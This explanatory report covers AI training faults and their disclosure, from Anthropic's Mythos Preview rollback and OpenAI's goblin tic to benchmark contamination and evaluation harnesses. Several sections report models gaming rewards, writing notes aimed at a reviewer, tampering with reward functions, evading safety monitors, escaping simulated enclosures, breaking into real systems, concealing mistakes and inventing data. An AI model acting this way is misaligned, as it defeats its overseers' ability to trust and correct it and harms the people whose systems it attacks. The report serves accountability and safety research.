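In its May 2025 system card for Claude 4, Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally left a fine-tuning dataset out of the training of early versions of Claude Opus 4. Those versions were too willing to follow harmful instructions in a system prompt, and restoring the dataset largely fixed the problem.

Even an accurate log of what went into those early versions would not have revealed the error by itself. Someone had to compare the log with a list of what should have gone in. Anthropic volunteered this information when it released the model, though outsiders had little chance of discovering the error because the public never used the affected versions.

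### Three discarded days of Mythos Preview

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released in April to only a few partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic described the episode on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Anthropic staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The prompts in some RL environments did mention one, and the model had carried the habit over to other tasks. The model was also exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding too many disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed the environments so that it would not learn them again, and resumed training.

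OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o returned users to an older model, and they could see the difference. Anthropic, by contrast, returned an unfinished model to an earlier state, and nobody outside the company could have inferred from the final weights that the three days had happened.

Anthropic's August post, published about six months after the rollback, gives its date only as "in February". According to the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version on February 24, after a 24-hour review for signs of misalignment. These dates don't show whether staff received a version from before or after the rollback. This matters because the card's results come from the final version unless otherwise stated, while some of the misbehaviour it describes comes from earlier ones. The card has a changelog, but it covers corrections to the document, such as two misspelled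 model names and a quotation from the wrong model.

### When the reward code saw the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If the reward code also has access to it, training may teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, regardless of what the model is doing. Anthropic therefore tries to keep the reasoning away from the reward code. However, it disclosed in its risk report for Mythos Preview that a technical error had exposed the reasoning to the reward code in about 8% of training episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

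The most detailed criticism comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood points out that this was at least the second independent error of its kind. An earlier one had affected less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also trained on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because it had not decided how much it wanted to avoid this. Redwood argues that the earlier error should have led Anthropic to rework its process, and that safety assessments lose their value if a company can't be confident that training went as planned.

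The errors differ greatly in how hard they would have been to find. Redwood suggests that reading 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code received would probably have revealed the larger one. If a fault affects a share $p$ of episodes and an inspector reads $n$ of them at random, the chance of seeing at least one affected episode is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p=0.08$ and $n=100$, the inspector has a more than 99.9% chance of seeing at least one affected episode. With $p=0.0001$, the upper limit for the smaller error, the chance is only about 1%, and the inspector would need to read roughly 30,000 episodes to raise it to 95%. Redwood proposes an automatic test that would work at that scale. A program changes only the reasoning in a recorded episode and checks whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that a process to catch faulty environments fairly reliably before training would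 have taken a couple of person-weeks to build, though it says it is speculating about how Anthropic works.

One reader's comment on the post quotes a line, apparently from Anthropic, that says the error occurred in three areas: using a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. Since all the affected episodes came from those areas, the share within them must have been higher than the overall 8%, perhaps much higher.

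Nobody has shown how much the exposure changed the models. One Redwood Research author thinks Claude models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, but guesses that these accidents are not the main cause. Redwood also notes that Anthropic's risk assessment did not rely much on reading the chain of thought, and praises the company for disclosing the errors. OpenAI has also disclosed some accidental grading of reasoning, although Redwood credits it with apparently avoiding the mistake.

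### The freeze of April 2026

Anthropic's remedy was part of a larger set of fixes. It had been building tools to catch bad habits during reinforcement learning since Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it noticed the model's tendency to reward hack only late in training. The tools grew from a few classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to an automated review of every environment before and during training. But a person still had to decide what to do about each flagged environment, and by spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It also traced the exposed reasoning to several misconfigurations in the software that ran the environments.

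In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month. The freeze applied to changes to the environments, not to training itself. During the freeze, one group of engineers rebuilt the software while the owners of individual environments tested and repaired theirs. Rewards and environments must now follow an agreed specification, which includes technical measures to reduce the risk of training on reasoning. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to be recertified before it could be used in another training run.

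Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix during the freeze and reinstated them only once they were fixed. The problems in these environments varied widely in importance. A task so broken that every attempt gets the same score wastes computing power and teaches the model little, whereas a task that the model can pass by cheating teaches it to cheat. Anthropic does not say how much of the 10% was due to reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration, or which finished models had trained on the flagged environments.

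Fixing the environments also depended on human reviewers accepting the automated monitors' flags. In some cases, reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag but does not say how many correct flags were dismissed. The disclosure is still useful because it shows that an environment can be flawed even when records show that a reviewer cleared it.

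Anthropic changed its environments again that summer, after reporting on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during hacking exercises. It paused higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models for several weeks. During the pause, it built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment, and adapted the version used in training so that it would not reward the model for evading detection. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by August 31, although some environments remained paused. This is the only one of Anthropic's training changes described here that the company disclosed while the work was still under way.

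### The experiment on 80 flawed environments

Anthropic suspected that flawed environments had contributed to the summer's incidents, so it deliberately trained a model of the Opus class, its line of large models, on 80 real RL environments with flaws. A model had cheated in some of them during at least one real training run, and reviewers had found that the others were open to cheating.

The researchers then put the model through simulations based partly on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Another language model simulated the result of every action, so no real systems were at risk. The model tended to break out of its simulated enclosure and attack other simulated systems. It would also tamper with its own reward function, give advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader, and keep trying to get around safety monitoring so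 that it could cheat. Anthropic ran the hacking simulations on a version of the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

The result supports the claim that a model trained on enough environments where cheating is rewarded may become willing to take a long series of harmful actions to complete a task. It is weaker evidence about any particular released model, because all 80 environments were hackable, whereas Anthropic flagged a little over a tenth of its production mix, and for a range of problems. The August post compares the model with its state before the extra training, not with a copy trained on 80 sound environments, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the cheating from that of more reinforcement learning. Anthropic does not claim that cheating in training was the only cause of the incidents.

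In a later assessment, Anthropic looked for the origin of what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing with its task. For example, Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly concluded that the real internet was a simulation. Anthropic examined its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series and found no definitive root cause. The bias appeared in records of reinforcement learning but did not become more frequent during training, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding it. Adding more environments designed for alignment training reduced the bias.

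The same assessment also weakens the contrast between the deliberately spoiled model and the public ones. In a new simulation of a misconfigured hacking exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, about 30% of the time. These tests differed from those in the August post, and Anthropic is unsure how well they predict real behaviour.

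### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's most complete account of a faulty reward concerns a much less serious problem. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation step by step.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins in its responses asked the investigators to include the word "goblin". Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming at the time.

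With GPT-5.4 the increase was larger, and OpenAI found that it came mostly from users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles on offer. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Compared with the average for all other responses, the rate of goblins per Nerdy response was

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78$$

times as high. That could have been an effect of the personality's system prompt alone, since it asked for playful language. To find out whether training was involved, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give the creature versions higher scores, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

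OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet creatures also appeared without the prompt. The investigators tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each, so they concluded that the habit had transferred to answers given without the prompt. They also described how the habit could reinforce itself. The reward favours playful answers, some of which contain goblins. Developers then use some of the model's answers for supervised fine-tuning, which makes goblins more likely. The investigators found many examples with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. They also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics of the same kind, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

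OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It launched without the Nerdy personality but mentioned creatures even more often than GPT-5.4, which fits OpenAI's view that the habit had spread through training. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction telling the model not to mention pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in Boing Boing's *ChatGPT goblin infestation explained* (2026).

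OpenAI left a known fault in GPT-5.5's weights and used a written instruction to suppress it. It also published a command that lets Codex users delete the instruction and see how the model behaves without it. Outsiders can rarely undo a developer's fix, and they can here only because OpenAI made the fix with text instead of training.

The evidence is good for such a subtle habit, since OpenAI compared outputs for the same task and then checked separately for transfer. But the 76.2% figure gives only the direction of the bias, and OpenAI does not publish its size. The reward could have scored outputs with goblins slightly higher in most datasets, or much higher in a few. OpenAI published the account about five months after the first check, largely because it had not looked for a cause until the problem grew.

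### OpenAI's disclosure process of September 2026

Before September 2026, OpenAI had no systematic way to decide when to publish such findings. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company calling its earlier disclosures "ad hoc" and less frequent than ideal. OpenAI had often waited until it could report several cases together, or had added them to a new model's system card. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16 with six initial reports, set up a regular process.

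Any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. The safety and alignment teams then investigate and decide whether to make the case public. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days, and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed deadline. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), the Hugging Face incident would have counted as complex, so the deadlines would not have applied to the most serious case OpenAI had disclosed.

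OpenAI took much longer than either deadline to publish the six initial cases. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists the dates on which OpenAI discovered most of them. It found one on August 9, another on July 9 and several on May 25, which was 38, 69 and 114 days before publication. The behaviour sometimes began earlier. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one case to October 2025. If the deadlines under the new process run from when a team classifies a case, and not from when the behaviour occurs or somebody discovers it, a report could meet its deadline and still appear months after the behaviour was discovered.

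Two of the six cases show faults in training that an outsider could not have found. In one case, Asianet Newsable reports that models tried to conceal mistakes, invented missing historical data and hid differences between versions of their sources during training for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the other, models used an internal software repository to exchange requests and answers between training samples that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated. If one attempt at a task can get an answer from another, its score no longer measures what it achieved by itself.

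OpenAI's reporting process responds to behaviour, not to changes in training. If it had existed in April 2025, the thumbs-up signal would probably have led to a report, but only after someone recognized the sycophancy. If OpenAI doubled the weight of a reward and nobody noticed anything strange, nobody would have a reason to flag the change. OpenAI also intends to publish reports even when it has not fully corrected the behaviour, so a case can become public before anyone knows which reward was responsible.

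OpenAI also decides what to leave out. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* says that the company described the six reports as an initial set, not a full account of known cases, and that they did not reflect the full range of severity. OpenAI had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after other people reported them. For example, it knew that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki that spring, but it did not consider this a security incident and did not disclose it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure has limits and that a change in the law would last longer.

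Publishing quickly can also lead to errors. In its July report, Anthropic described its models' break-ins as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a longer analysis, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. A second search covered about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity. Anthropic is now setting up its own regular process for publishing findings about model behaviour. Early reports under either process would be easier to trust if the companies kept the original text available and dated each correction.

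### Which facts the accounts include

The cases with the fullest accounts differ in what they let a reader reconstruct.

| Case | Dates | Amount of training affected | Description of the reward | Tests after the fix | Time until the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Launch and rollback to the day, none for the training change | No figure | Based on users' ratings, no weighting | Promised, no scores | 7 days after rollout |
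| Mythos Preview rollback | Month only | Three days of one run | Purpose of one reward (honesty) | No scores | About six months |
| Environment freeze | Month only | Over 10% of environments | Types of fault | Certification, no pass rate | About four months |
| Goblins | Mostly months | No share of training | Part of the personality prompt | Word counts in live use | About five months after the first check |

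The companies measure the extent of a fault in different units, so their numbers are hard to compare. Anthropic gives the length of the rollback in days but not the length of the run, so readers can't tell whether it discarded a tenth of the reinforcement learning or a hundredth. It also counts flagged environments, but a tenth of the environments could supply far more or less than a tenth of the episodes. Redwood's post describes the same figure as 8% of episodes and then as 8% of environments, as if the two were equivalent. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries in one of the September cases, but that number is hard to interpret without the total it searched.

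Neither company has published the full text or code of a faulty reward. OpenAI's goblin post comes closest, but the Nerdy prompt it prints is an instruction to the model, not the reward used to score the model's output. Without the reward, a reader can't tell whether the scoring rule was badly worded or the grader favored outputs that mentioned goblins. The remedies would differ, since rewriting a rule does little to correct a grader's bias.

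Companies also rarely publish results from the same test run before and after a change. OpenAI's charts show mentions of goblins becoming rarer after it retired the Nerdy personality, but that change removed a prompt and did not retrain the model. In the sycophancy case, OpenAI restored the old version and published no scores for either version. Anthropic could make a useful comparison with little effort if it kept the last checkpoint from the three days of training it discarded. It could run the same reward-hacking tests on that checkpoint and on one from three days after the restart, then publish both results.

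## How much can a change of training data move a reported result?

A change to the last sixth of a training run can move a test score by more than ten points. The clearest public comparison comes from Marin, whose developers finished training their 32-billion-parameter model twice from the same checkpoint and published both sets of scores.

### Marin's two cooldowns

At step 160,000, after one full pass through its main web dataset, Marin began a cooldown of 32,000 steps (1.074 trillion tokens), which the developers called Bison. After finding faults in Bison, they went back to the step-160,000 checkpoint and ran a second cooldown, Mantis, with the same length and optimizer schedule and about 70% of the data mixture unchanged. The table compares both results with those of Olmo 2 32B, which the developers regard as the best earlier model with open data and code.

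| Test | Bison | Mantis | Olmo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 54.7 | 69.1 | 76.4 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 29.3 | 42.7 | 23.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 10.4 | 15.3 | 12.7 |
| Average of 19 tests | 63.0 | 65.2 | 63.2 |

GSM8K, HumanEval and MATH account for about three quarters of the rise in the average. Most of the other scores moved by less than two points, and one fell by almost three. Still, Marin's model went from slightly behind Olmo 2 on average to two points ahead of it when Mantis replaced Bison.

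This was close to a controlled experiment, but the developers changed several things at once. They replaced a set of mathematics data from Ai2's Dolmino collection with another, MegaMath. They also increased the share of datasets devoted to mathematics from about 5% of the mixture to about 15%, making room by cutting scientific papers, encyclopedia pages and instruction examples by roughly two fifths. At about step 174,000, partway through Mantis, they added educational Python code.

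They also changed how they shuffled the data. In Bison, the software picked the next block of data with the formula

$$p(x)=(ax+b)\bmod N,$$

where $x$ is the position in the training order, $N$ is the number of blocks, and $a$ and $b$ are fixed numbers. As long as $a$ and $N$ share no common factor, the model reads every block exactly once. But if $a$ is 1, it reads them in the order in which they are stored, and a very small $a$ is not much better. Long stretches of training can then consist of related text. Near step 190,000 the training loss moved to a new level and stayed there, as it normally does when developers change the mixture, though nobody had changed it. For Mantis, the team used a Feistel shuffle, which splits each block's number into two halves and scrambles them over several rounds. The shift did not come back.

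The added Python code is the obvious explanation for the gain on HumanEval, but parts of MegaMath are also code, and Marin reports that validation losses improved across the board, not only on code. To separate the effects of the mathematics data, the shuffle and the Python code, the developers would need a cooldown for each of the eight combinations. They ran two, and the other six would take about 6.4 trillion tokens, as many as were used to train the entire final model.

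### The test file that lowered a score

The developers first saw signs of a problem when Bison scored about 22 points below the weakest model in Marin's comparison on GSM8K, yet did much better when they put the questions in a different format. They traced this to contamination from a file of GSM8K test questions in the Dolmino bundle. They had already corrected their preparation code to leave the file out, but the cooldown used an older copy of the dataset that was still on the cluster. A change log that listed only code versions would have shown the file as removed.

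Contamination normally raises a score, but Marin's developers think it lowered this one. The standard evaluation harness shows the model worked solutions with calculator notes, which repeat each calculation between double angle brackets. Dolmino's copies of the questions have no such notes. The developers think the model had learned the plain version so well that it assigned the annotated version a very low probability, which disrupted its answers. The model did better without the notes, which fits this explanation. But the explanation may be incomplete, because Bison also did badly on MATH, where the developers have no reason to suspect contamination.

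Mantis's 14-point gain on GSM8K therefore combines the effects of removing contaminated data, tripling the amount of mathematics and shuffling the data better. A common check for contamination, looking for suspiciously high scores, would have missed it in Bison.

### What percentage of which total?

Readers can easily mistake a dataset's share of one phase for its share of the whole run. The largest part of MegaMath, a set of web pages, makes up 5.57% of the published Mantis mixture. Mantis was only 1.074 trillion of the 6.437 trillion tokens behind the final weights, so the dataset's share of the run is

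$$\frac{0.0557\times 1.074}{6.437}\approx 0.0093,$$

or about 0.93%. Even this is probably a little high, because the developers reduced the shares of the selected sources when they added the Python code. The mathematics component of Bison, at 1.08% of that cooldown, comes to about 0.18% of a complete run.

A developer could truthfully publish either figure. The share of the whole run shows how much of the data the model saw, but it makes late additions look negligible. Data from late in training seems to affect the model more. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model on 210 billion tokens, with ten experiments inserted into the same run. In one, they added faint noise to some of the training text as a watermark, then tried to detect its traces in the model. Watermarks from later in training were easier to detect.

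Bordt and Pawelczyk's other experiments show that a small amount of data can change a result. Unlike Marin, they have a direct comparison, because the original Olmo model differs only in lacking the inserted data. Replacing 0.09% of the training data with synthetic school mathematics significantly raised accuracy on problems of that kind, including some slightly harder than any in the training data. A table of the data for the whole run, rounded to the nearest percent, would omit this mathematics data. They also planted benchmark questions with their answers. Questions repeated four times raised the score by about one point, and questions repeated 144 times raised it by 19. Most of the effect of the less-repeated questions had faded by the end of training.

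### Short runs on selected data

Marin's 8-billion-parameter model is a second example. After the model's first cooldown, the developers tried short side runs at the same low learning rate, which they called "dessert" runs. They added synthetic mathematics from Dolmino that they had left out of the cooldown, as well as FLAN, Google's large collection of tasks written as instructions. GSM8K rose from 50.9% to 61.1% and MATH from 18.4% to 21.1%, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed. The ten-point gain on GSM8K is larger than the difference between many competing models of this size, though the developers were unimpressed with the results.

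Developers had already used short runs like these to choose data. For Llama 3, released in 2024, Meta briefly annealed a partly trained model on a mix of about 70% ordinary data and 30% data from the source it wanted to judge. Ai2 used an even split for Olmo 2 and called the method microannealing. Developers may add a source to the main run because it raised scores in a trial, even if they discard the trial's weights.

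Marin's developers found that replacing web text with supposedly better sources, such as scientific papers and encyclopedia articles, lowered the loss on similar papers and articles but did not raise test scores. Scores rose only when they included FLAN, and the best mixture was 70% ordinary data, 15% FLAN and 15% text from the supposedly better sources. With 30% FLAN and none of that text, the model did worse than with ordinary data alone. The developers believe that ordinary web pages contain more multiple-choice questions and similar material than papers do, so replacing web pages gave the model less practice with the format of the tests. If they are right, a knowledge benchmark partly measures how often a model has seen questions in that format.

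### Training on the test task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) measured this effect across 56 base models, which are released before any fine-tuning for chat. They define training on the test task as any use of knowledge about an evaluation when choosing training data. A developer can do this without including any test questions, for example by adding multiple-choice exercises to pretraining. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard the practice as cheating and doubt that anyone could prevent it.

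Developers can also automate the choice of training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that converts benchmark examples and ten million documents into numerical vectors and ranks the documents by their similarity to the examples. It then trains a classifier to extend the ranking to the whole collection. A developer who used this method could describe the selected data as "filtered web text", and a search of it for copied test questions might find none.

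Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models trained before and after November 2023, around the time that technical reports began to mention such practices. They fitted this equation to the scores:

$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r+\epsilon$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computing power used in pretraining, $r$ is the score from guessing, and $c_e$ is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing. $N$ is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, and $\epsilon$ is random error. The advantage of newer models after allowing for computing power is $\theta$, which was more than 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

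They then gave every model the same extra training before testing it. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K, with three passes over each set. Older models improved greatly, while newer ones improved only a little. Afterwards $\theta$ was small and not statistically significant. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the ranking of 56, and one moved by 21. On MMLU, the average was 4.8 places and the maximum was 16. Before the extra training, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 and the older Pythia family. Afterwards, all three families performed about as well as their computing power predicted.

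Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, researchers fine-tuned some of the older models on task data, which gave them roughly the advantage that newer models had. The second used two benchmarks where models normally choose the most likely continuation of a sentence. Newer models had no advantage in that format, but one appeared when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. Memorized test questions would not easily explain this, since the content was the same in both forms.

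The adjustment requires additional training on suitable data, which is unavailable for many subjects. The choice of data also affects the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small Qwen model on about a thousand examples from each of several reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. An evaluator who applies the adjustment therefore also needs a record of the additional training and its data.

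### When random rewards seem to work

Not knowing what data a model was trained on earlier can also mislead researchers about reinforcement learning. In a common method, a program gives the model a reward of 1 if its final answer to a problem matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, this way raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points. Assigning rewards at random still raised the score by 21.4 points, rewarding incorrect answers raised it by 24.1, and rewarding only the right format raised it by 13.8.

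Anyone who tested a new reward on Qwen alone could mistake a large gain for evidence that the reward was good. The same training often did nothing for Llama 3 or Olmo 2, so the explanation had to involve something Qwen had learned earlier, though researchers still disagree about what it was.

The first proposal begins with the training algorithm, GRPO. It samples a group of answers to each question and compares each reward $r_i$ with the group's mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$:

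$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

A positive $A_i$ makes the tokens in answer $i$ more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. With random rewards, these changes average out to zero. But GRPO also clips large changes. Once a token's probability has risen above $1+\varepsilon$ times its old value, or fallen below $1-\varepsilon$ times it, only updates that move it back towards the old value count.

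Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example of clipping with $\varepsilon=0.2$ in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. A token with an old probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. A token with an old probability of 0.85 has a lower limit of 0.68, but its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping can only push this second token's probability up, so random rewards can strengthen whatever the model was already likely to do.

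Shao and colleagues argue that Qwen picked up a habit in pretraining of reasoning by writing computer code without running it. When the model was trained with spurious rewards, the share of its answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90%. In their view, the training brought out this useful habit, and the model learned nothing about mathematics from the reward.

Wu and colleagues think that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had mainly memorized the answers. When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% of the problems and answered 2.4% correctly. On a version of LiveMathBench from May 2025, after Qwen2.5's release, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly. This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen much of MATH-500.

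To test whether memory also explained the gains, the researchers wrote a program to generate arithmetic expressions that no model could have memorized. They trained on 700 expressions of five or ten steps and tested on 300 others. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards produced small and unstable gains at best, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model's performance. They concluded that contamination was the main cause of the gains. This conclusion is less secure than the results, because the new test differs from MATH-500 in subject and difficulty as well as in novelty, and its reward rises gradually as the answer gets closer. Random rewards might, for example, reinforce a habit that helps with word problems but not with long divisions.

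Later work has made a single explanation harder to defend. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that Llama benefited from spurious rewards on two kinds of logic puzzle. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives a mathematical limit on the effect of clipping and argues that the effect is too small to teach a model anything. In its analysis, clipping makes a model's outputs less varied, which does not by itself make them more accurate. The paper also reports gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. The Llama result is stronger evidence against contamination, because QwQ comes from the same developers as Qwen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), however, defends a version of the memory explanation, in which training with spurious rewards switches Qwen from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

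In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers gave an Olmo 2 checkpoint "questions" made of random tokens, preceded by an ordinary instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and rewarded its answers by coin toss. After 500 steps, accuracy on real held-out problems had risen from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The outcome was very different without the instruction. The random questions held no answers to recall, so the instruction must have prompted some ability the model already had. The size of the effect also depended on the model's state before training, even when the sampled answers and rewards were identical.

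Part of the disagreement may be about the starting score, since almost any training will seem to help if that score understates what the model can do. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized ones and found discrepancies. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post from the *Spurious Rewards* team, reports that a deliberately irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training.

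*Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review, calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. It also notes that Qwen's gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition newer than the model. Contamination would explain this, but so might the difficulty of the problems.

Better records would settle some of this. As Marin points out, outsiders don't know the details of Qwen's pretraining mixture. With access to the data, a researcher could search for the MATH-500 problems and count the copies. Learning how much of the 21.4 points came from those copies would also require training a second model without them, as Bordt and Pawelczyk did on a small scale.

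### If the data made the model better, does the cause matter?

A developer could reasonably object that choosing better data is part of the job. Mantis is better than Bison at writing Python, and a programmer who uses it doesn't need to know why. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues make a similar concession, using the example of the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organizers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

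The objection is right about the model, but an explanation of the model's scores can still be wrong. Suppose Marin had published only the Mantis scores and credited Mantis's 2-point lead over Olmo 2 to QK-Norm, the change to the attention layers that had stopped the loss spikes. The scores would be accurate and the model just as useful. But Bison also had QK-Norm and was slightly behind Olmo 2, so another laboratory that copied the architecture and expected the same lead would be disappointed.

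Contamination is different, since a model that has memorized the answers to 500 test problems is no better at solving a new one. Its score is therefore a wrong measure of its ability, whatever the developer says about the cause.

Familiarity with a type of test falls in between, and its value depends on what the user plans to do. Someone who uses a base model as it is gets the full benefit of its practice with multiple-choice questions, but someone who will fine-tune it anyway may get almost none, because fine-tuning on a few hundred thousand examples can bring a rival model to the same level.

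Wang and Heckel propose a way to tell which gains will last. They train each model by reinforcement learning, first on a single solved example and then on the benchmark's questions without the answers, where they reward whatever answer the model gives most often. Before this training, published versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra reasoning training beat the base model by an average of 27 points, and afterward the gap nearly disappeared. To check that the models had not just adapted to the test questions, they trained on half of MATH-500 and tested on the other half, and the scores were almost the same. That check would not detect material memorized in pretraining, which could be in both halves, so for Qwen some of what they call familiarity may be contamination. However, Llama models showed a similar pattern.

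One group of models, which had learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, still did better than the base model after both had received the same preparation. Better data seems to have improved these models more than a little practice with the test could.

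## How much can a change of evaluation method move a reported result?

A developer can raise a model's score by tens of points without further training. In September 2026, the nonprofit ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two evaluation harnesses and published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day. Scores also change when testers treat cheating differently, correct or replace questions, or let a developer try many versions of a model and report the best one.

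### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

The test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The score depends partly on how many actions the model needs compared with people.

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why the harness matters so much for these games. The company had investigated why its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%, and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still received its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

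OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarized a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens.

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's score with each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

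| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline figures come from different rows. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses is never less than 36 points and reaches 80 at "low". Runs with the Provider Adapter also cost less at every level, about $17,000 to $23,000, against $26,000 to $50,000 with the Standard harness. More reasoning effort mostly helps a great deal with the Standard harness, though the model oddly does better with no reasoning than with a little, whereas effort hardly matters with the Provider Adapter. A researcher with scores from only one harness could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the model.

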